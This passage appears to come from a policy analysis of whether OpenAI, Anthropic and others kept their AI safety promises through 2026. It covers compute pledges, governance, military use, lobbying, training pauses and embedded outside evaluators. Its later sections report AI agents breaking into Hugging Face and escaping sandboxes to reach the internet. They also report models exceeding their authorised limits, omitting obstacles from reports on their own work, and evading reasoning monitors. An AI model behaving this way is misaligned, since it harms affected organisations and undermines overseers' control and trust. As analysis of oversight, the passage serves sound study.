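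OpenAI had some basis for this, because in 2023 it wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it expected them to contribute to controlling superintelligent systems, and it described its work on the safety of current products, including misuse and bias, as separate and additional. The company presented its 2024 answer as a restatement, but it was a looser promise, because if the promise covers safety work in general, OpenAI can count that other work towards the 20%.

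The original wording was already hard to check. The Decoder described the promise as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the power "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include future purchases. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether OpenAI would spread the compute evenly over the four years or provide most of it in the fourth.

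Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. On the narrow reading, it promised 20 units in total. It could provide 5 a year, or 1 a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. If the company's total use grew to 500 units a year by the end, 5 units would be 1% of it. A reader who expected OpenAI to use a fifth of its chips on the problem would have been badly wrong even if the company had kept its promise.

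The four years don't end until July 2027, so nobody can yet prove a breach of the promise's literal terms. To show it was on track, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much of that it had used since, and what it counted as relevant work. But a reasonable listener in 2023 would have expected the new team to have plenty of compute, and by that standard the promise failed within a year.

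### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI capped investors' and employees' profits, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. OpenAI also reserved for the non-profit the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

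In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to end its non-profit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, would "run and control" the business, while the non-profit would own shares and do charitable work in areas like health care and education. OpenAI said it had expected in 2019 to need about $10 billion, but large companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI and investors wanted ordinary shares. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure in bid to stay ahead* (2024) described the plan as removing restrictions the non-profit had imposed. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, objected that a rich non-profit alongside the business might leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit"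 model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

OpenAI gave up its plan to end non-profit control in May 2025, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. OpenAI (2025) promised that the non-profit would remain in control and added, "That will not change." It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. It also removed the cap on profits. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many.

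OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to its *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and appoints all its directors, while Microsoft owns about 27%. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, compares the result with what came before.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
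|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Non-profit's control | Over management | None | Over safety and security decisions; appoints directors |
| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Non-profit receives profits above a cap | Yes | No | No, but it may receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |
| Non-profit's share of the business | About 2% | Reportedly 9–19% | 26% |

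The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. The most useful one for safety is that a committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides unless the board reverses the decision. But an unpublished document from September 2024 apparently defines some of the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell exactly what they are.

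Control also depends on the directors, most of whom sit on both boards. They are supposed to put the mission first when they act for the Foundation, and to weigh shareholders' interests in most decisions when they act for the business. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people could do this consistently. It also points out that shareholders can, by a two-thirds vote, remove up to a third of the business's directors in any twelve months.

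The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second Foundation director who did not also sit on the business's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics on the deal's first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent, since only two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not sit on the business's board. That is a fair criticism of the agreement, but OpenAI met its terms on time.

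A special class of share lets the Foundation control OpenAI's board even if it sells its whole 26% stake, as Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. This control will matter more once outside shareholders can buy in. By June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. It later postponed the sale, and in November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought OpenAI would be ready in 2027, as Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году* reported, citing Reuters.

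Keeping the non-profit in control seems to have hurt OpenAI's fundraising less than the company had suggested. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reports Altman saying that the Japanese investor SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes him as saying that investors were "happy to continue to fund us". Investors had reason to be happy, because they were getting ordinary shares with no cap on profits.

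OpenAI therefore kept part of its original assurance, after announcing a plan to abandon all of it. The attorneys general were probably much of the reason. They could sue, and California later sued OpenAI over a separate matter, the Hugging Face attack, in November 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The attorneys general's powers would have been a better guide to who would control OpenAI than the company's assurances.

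### Military use

OpenAI's usage policies banned the use of its models for "military and warfare" until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using the models to develop weapons or harm people. The Intercept, a news site, reported the deletion within days. OpenAI explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

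Meta's rules for its Llama models also prohibited military use. In November 2024 it made an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors, arguing that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models led the field. The ban had been hard to enforce because anyone could download Llama and run it where Meta could not monitor it. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an earlier version of the model.

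Google's pledge lasted longest. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It let the contract lapse. It also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with its new principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. This is good evidence that the pledge influenced Google's behaviour for a time. In February 2025 Google removed the list of prohibited uses, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

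The Future of Life Institute also lists Anthropic among the companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. The institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Whether or not that report is accurate, these limits permit a great deal of military work, and a reader would be wrong to take them as a general refusal to take part in war.

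OpenAI, Meta and Google revised their policies on military use rather than breaching them, and their reasons may be sincere. But they could have made the same case for helping democracies when they wrote the original bans, and by the time they revised them, their opportunities to sell AI to governments had grown considerably. An outsider who understood the original policies correctly could still have been wrong about what the companies would be doing two years later.

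### Regulation

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to grant and withdraw licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability. A month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to ease its AI Act. In 2022 the company had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, a category that carries much stricter duties under the Act.

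The two positions don't strictly conflict, because Altman wanted licences for powerful future systems, while the European dispute was largely about systems already on sale. But OpenAI supported strict regulation when it was only an idea, with no bill that would soon impose burdens on the company, and resisted it when the AI Act was about to become law.

California's bill SB 1047 tested both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in August, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions.

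Anthropic declined to support the first version of the bill and asked for specific changes. It wanted the state to penalise companies mainly after a catastrophe rather than enforce detailed rules beforehand. The legislature accepted several of its requests, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic's requests had weakened it, but the company became more supportive after getting much of what it asked for, so the requests were probably more than an excuse to oppose the bill.

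In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill that became law that month. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic noted that it already did much of this, so the law required it to change little and imposed similar duties on its competitors. OpenAI had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed up to the European code of practice or a federal safety agreement. That would have reduced duplication but also let a company choose the rules it found easier.

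A company can oppose one bill and still sincerely want regulation. The bill may be badly drafted, or each state may be about to pass its own version. The claim to want regulation is more believable if the company says which provisions it objects to, names a text it would accept, and supports that text when legislators offer it. Anthropic did most of this with California's SB 1047. OpenAI's preference for federal law was reasonable, but Congress was not close to passing an equivalent in 2024, so defeating the California bill meant having no such rule for the time being.

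OpenAI's position became more specific in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety rules. It also backed the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which cites Politico. This bipartisan House proposal would require leading developers to give outside evaluators access to their development work. OpenAI's support for the bill is better evidence than the 2023 testimony, because Congress could pass the bill and OpenAI would then have to obey it. The burden on OpenAI would depend on what happens after a model fails an evaluation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that companies must also have a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

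A company can also support a law that binds every competitor much more easily than it can pause alone, because a well-enforced law stops rivals from gaining by racing ahead. A company that sincerely fears the technology but won't stop alone should therefore welcome such a law. If it opposes every binding rule that has a real chance of passing, its warnings deserve less weight.

Political spending complicates the positions of both OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws and promote a lighter national framework. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are weaker evidence about OpenAI than a company donation would be. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public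 First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Spending this money is evidence that Anthropic wants some regulation, but not that it would support a rule that hurt it more than its competitors.

The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. OpenAI's new structure doesn't require this. The duty to put the mission before shareholders covers safety and security decisions but doesn't explicitly extend to lobbying, an omission that Not For Private Gain presents as a shortcoming.

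### What outsiders could check and what it would have cost

OpenAI's compute promise was the hardest for outsiders to check, because only the company knew its total compute and how much its researchers used. Outsiders could read the military policies, but they could rarely see what an army did with a model. Companies' positions on bills often become public in letters, while private lobbying may become public only through a records request. OpenAI's structure was the easiest to check, because it appears in legal filings and two attorneys general have a right to regular meetings with the company.

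Companies dropped some promises even though anyone could check whether they were kept. Google and OpenAI removed their restrictions on military use from public documents, and no authority could stop them. OpenAI's non-profit kept some control because officials could both see what the company was doing and challenge it in court.

How much a company had to give up to keep a promise mattered at least as much. Giving the Superalignment team more chips would have left fewer for products, and refusing military work meant staying out of a growing market. By contrast, OpenAI could keep its non-profit in control once investors had uncapped shares, and Anthropic could support SB 53 without changing much of what it did.

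Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, faces a similar test as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say that its filing leaves it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. That pledge will be much easier to check, because it sets a minimum and share transfers leave records.

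## What companies did in 2026 when caution became expensive

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their best models and stopped some training, and Anthropic lost its business with the American military. These decisions are better evidence than most promises because the companies gave something up. But a company may also hold back because it has just had an accident, because investigators are watching, or because a delay suits its sales plans, though the dates rule out some of these explanations.

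### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI first restricted its own research before it had any sign that a model had reached the Critical level. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the rest of the work case by case.

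On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it ran as an agent, including in training. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

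On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader measure. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. On 1 September the company declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It reserved the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

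OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level. It began restricting Astra more than three weeks before it declared that the model had reached that level, earlier than the policy's text strictly required. But by the time of the declaration, it had chosen its safeguards, restarted the large run and was two days from release, so the promise never forced it to stop completely. A company that decides when to declare a threshold crossed can always prepare first. Here that looks more prudent than evasive, because OpenAI made its suspicion public within a day.

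The threshold best explains the restrictions on Astra, since they closely followed the test results and OpenAI says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. The threshold and the attack are not entirely separate causes, though. Agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some of them belonged to the same model family as Astra, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The attack must explain the July restrictions, which came before the Astra results. The cause of the two-week pause is less clear, because OpenAI said the pause followed the attack but did not say when it began. In a September post, OpenAI attributed the pause to the attack alone.

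No written commitment clearly required OpenAI to pause training on models below the Critical level, and the company said its new approach "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Someone relying only on the framework would have expected less caution than OpenAI showed.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the total. It did estimate that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored. Three months later, in November, OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal deployments in which its models use tools. By its own account, it was still using the extra computing power, which is more persuasive than a single two-week pause. The pause also left much of the business unaffected. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that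 smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It disclosed this on 23 October and said it had barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

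Before resuming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on breaking out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and said it had seen no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest standard, and OpenAI alone decided its defences were good enough. METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. In October, they said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

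A breakout prompted this pause, not a test result, so a capability threshold doesn't explain it. OpenAI had promised that month to respond to any unacceptable risk, "including by slowing or stopping" development, but OpenAI itself would decide which risks were unacceptable. The breakout is almost enough to explain the timing. Legal exposure probably mattered too. More than 15 states had opened investigations into the Hugging Face attack by 12 September, and OpenAI would have found it hard to defend continuing to train as usual after another escape. The investigations and the breakout both came before the pause, so the dates can't show how much each contributed.

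OpenAI kept releasing products during those 11 days, with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. The pause applied to the training and internal use of its most capable models, so these releases didn't contradict it, but they mean that OpenAI gave up research time and little current revenue.

OpenAI did give up a product at the end of the month. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report that the company had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within such limits. In one test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs,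 while GPT-6 Astra never tried.

Shelving a finished or nearly finished flagship shows restraint more clearly than pausing training, because OpenAI could have sold the model within weeks. The framework's capability levels didn't forbid the release. But OpenAI had written that safeguards for a model at the Critical level must also cover unauthorised actions by the model itself, so it would have struggled to justify releasing a model that exceeded its instructions. OpenAI also had a substitute in GPT-6.1 Sol, which went on sale the day after Reuters' report and was advertised as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price.

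The gap in OpenAI's flagship line was short, as it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI had dealt with the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

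OpenAI also admitted new problems with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model more often left known obstacles out of reports on its own work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement. To address the hacking risk, OpenAI tightened the model's default limits, even though this made it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

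OpenAI withheld one model for exceeding its authority and released the next with several other faults, which it disclosed and partly corrected. An outsider could not have predicted from the published framework which faults would stop a release.

### Anthropic's restrictions on its own models

Anthropic decided in April not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, three months before the Hugging Face attack and before it had disclosed any serious incident of its own, so the decision doesn't seem to have been a reaction to incidents. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy also seem a poor explanation, because they mainly concern weapons and automated research, while the danger it described in Mythos was hacking. The remaining explanations are real concern about misuse or commercial advantage. A company may prefer to offer a very large model to a few partners if it lacks the chips to serve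 everyone, and a reputation for danger also brings publicity. The dates don't show which explanation is right.

By November Anthropic had changed the form of the restriction. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to a narrower group, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Both use the same underlying model and cost the same, but Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes and, through a security product, to its enterprise customers.

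Anthropic therefore moved from withholding a model to withholding only the less guarded version of one, which loses it far fewer sales. A prediction in April that it would keep models of this class from the public was wrong by November, but a prediction that it would limit access to their hacking abilities has so far been right.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused after a breach, and its pause was also narrow. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing the pause, according to 9to5Mac.

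### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive decision was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful uses". It objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When negotiations failed in late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, under two separate laws. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned the company across the government.

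In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the two wider bans. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

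The difference comes from the two laws. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the San Francisco court held that the first law requires the supplier to have a bad motive, and the appeals court didn't dispute that. But the appeals court read the second law as requiring only that the government's fear be reasonable. The government had shown that Claude declined some requests from one agency's researchers, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, saying it violated its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

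The court's majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the supply chain risk label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

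Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

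Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before its share offering. Anthropic is suing over the loss, so it has reason to give a high estimate, but even a small part of that amount would far exceed what most safety commitments cost to keep.

The usual alternative explanations are weak here. No capability threshold or earlier accident was involved, and legal exposure can't explain a refusal that created the legal trouble. A commercial motive is possible, since some customers and researchers may prefer a company that stands up to the Pentagon. Anthropic may not have foreseen the consequences when it first refused, because no American company had been treated this way before, so its conduct after March is more informative than the refusal. By then it knew the consequences and could presumably have ended the dispute by dropping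 the two limits, but it kept them even after a defeat in court. Backing down had also become more embarrassing, so it may have persisted partly because it had committed itself publicly, though for an outsider a public commitment predicts conduct as well as conviction does.

This does not generalise to all of Anthropic's promises. On 24 February, three days before Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic removed its pause commitment, a well-known promise about training. That same week, the same leadership held to two limits on use under heavy pressure. One of those limits may also last longer than the other. Anthropic opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but it opposes autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough for them, and it could one day decide that AI has become reliable enough.

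The dispute also made it riskier for AI companies to warn about their technology. In November a think tank aligned with Trump asked the court to side with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic could hardly have expected this when it issued most of its warnings, so the added risk doesn't make those earlier warnings more credible. In a brief supporting Anthropic, seventeen former national security officials argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to exclusion.

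### After the calls to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies and governments to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman agreed the same day. Neither promised that his company would slow down alone. The only step Anthropic promised to take regardless of what others did was to let in outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Other leaders also made proposals about testing that summer and autumn. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested an industry standards body in July, and Elon Musk called for companies to test each other's models before release, Rubio-Licht reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

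Companies kept releasing models at a fast pace. Reuters reported Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ASCII.jp reported the release of Claude Sonnet 5.5 later that month, and 9to5Google reported the announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

| Company | Released from 12 September to late November | Postponed, paused or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6 for all ChatGPT users (from 7 October), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | Share offering postponed to 2027; 11-day training pause; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
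| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (late September), Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Mythos 5.2 limited to verified organisations and enterprise customers |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September), Carbon (10 November), Hydrogen (12 November), Neon (18 November) | Restricted access to Argon at first |
| Meta | None in TecAdmin's list for November | Muse model, already delayed by 15 September |
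| xAI | None in TecAdmin's list for November | None known |

These dates show no slowdown. OpenAI released six language models in the eight weeks from 22 September, and TecAdmin calls November one of the busiest months yet for frontier models. Several of the six are cheaper versions of a flagship, so the count overstates the pace, but the flagship also improved. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, released eleven weeks earlier. The companies also kept competing hard on price. Anthropic cut the price of its top public model by a fifth on 9 November, and eight days later OpenAI matched that price by cutting its own by a fifth.

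These releases broke no promise, because nobody had promised to slow down. They are what we would expect from the first two-company game in the theory section, where both companies want a joint pause but neither will go first. Meta and xAI are not on the November list, but that is little evidence of restraint, since neither is known to have held anything back that month.

OpenAI paused and shelved a model within about two weeks of Altman's statement, but each decision had a more immediate cause, a breakout in one case and poor test results in the other. OpenAI had also paused in the summer, before anyone published these calls. The 2026 record as a whole suggests that accidents and alarming test results make companies stop, and that appeals to stop have had little separate effect so far.

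The postponed share offering is the only decision that Altman linked to the debate. He told Fortune in an interview released on 12 September that OpenAI would wait until 2027, and he cited safety concerns. But the state investigations were already open, and Senator Josh Hawley had announced his own two days earlier. These investigations also gave OpenAI a reason to wait, because it would have had to explain them to buyers of its shares. The order of events is consistent with either motive, and delaying a share sale doesn't by itself slow model development.

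A company may also finish training a model weeks or months before releasing it, so the November models could reflect decisions made before Amodei wrote his essay. If the companies began to train more slowly in the autumn, their release dates might not show it until 2027. Outsiders have little other evidence, because companies seldom announce when a large training run starts. OpenAI announced on 1 September that it had restarted one, but it had already told the public that this run was on hold.

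## The promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access

Amodei and Altman promised on the same day, and in similar terms, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both companies then negotiated with METR, among others. This allows an unusually close comparison of the two companies, because companies' safety promises usually differ in wording, date or subject.

### What the two companies promised

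An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. Amodei's pledge of 12 September covered Anthropic's most powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Six days later, Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators would have "access comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, speak directly to staff and check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. With this access, they could tell the public much of what it now has to take on trust.

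Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Ten days later, OpenAI began to specify the conditions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that companies would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions. Neither condition is unreasonable, since publishing an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers.

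On 29 September both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists its four points. Each company agreed to monitor its models with robust internal controls, to give an internal team the power to check those controls, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. It also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work as intended. The accord has no legal force, and its four points don't include employee-like access, so a company could satisfy them by hiring an auditor who never sees a model in training.

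### What they set up

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun work. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less information. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

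OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing what happens inside a model, will monitor training runs and help fix faults.

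Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two OpenAI agreements known in most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
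| Duration | Began by 15 October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff and internal messages | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others; no Slack | Pre-approved staff; no Slack |
| Excluded information | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Anything outside selected models, tests and records, unless OpenAI agrees |
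| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Payment and independence | METR uses its own funds | Has done joint research with OpenAI before | Unpaid; OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the team |

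METR's terms with Anthropic and OpenAI offer the cleanest comparison because the evaluator is the same. METR can assess Anthropic as a whole, while the first phase of its work at OpenAI covers one training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. In October, METR had proposed giving evaluators access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

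A narrow assessment can still find a serious problem. METR will be able to sample versions of the model saved during training, along with records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. If the largest run produced a model that misbehaves in ways OpenAI's own tests miss, METR has a reasonable chance of finding out, but much less chance of learning whether managers ignored a warning about it.

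### Measured against the open letter

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for independent evaluators, a range of organisations and expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in wide access. But they set out the conditions before either AI company had announced its terms with them, so the letter is a fairer test than one written afterwards.

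Neither company fully meets the condition on access. The signatories would exempt sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, which covers one of Anthropic's exclusions, but they would not exempt another, model architecture (the design of the model itself). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This exclusion could matter because, for example, monitoring often depends on reading a model's reasoning, and architecture affects how much of that reasoning appears as text a person can read.

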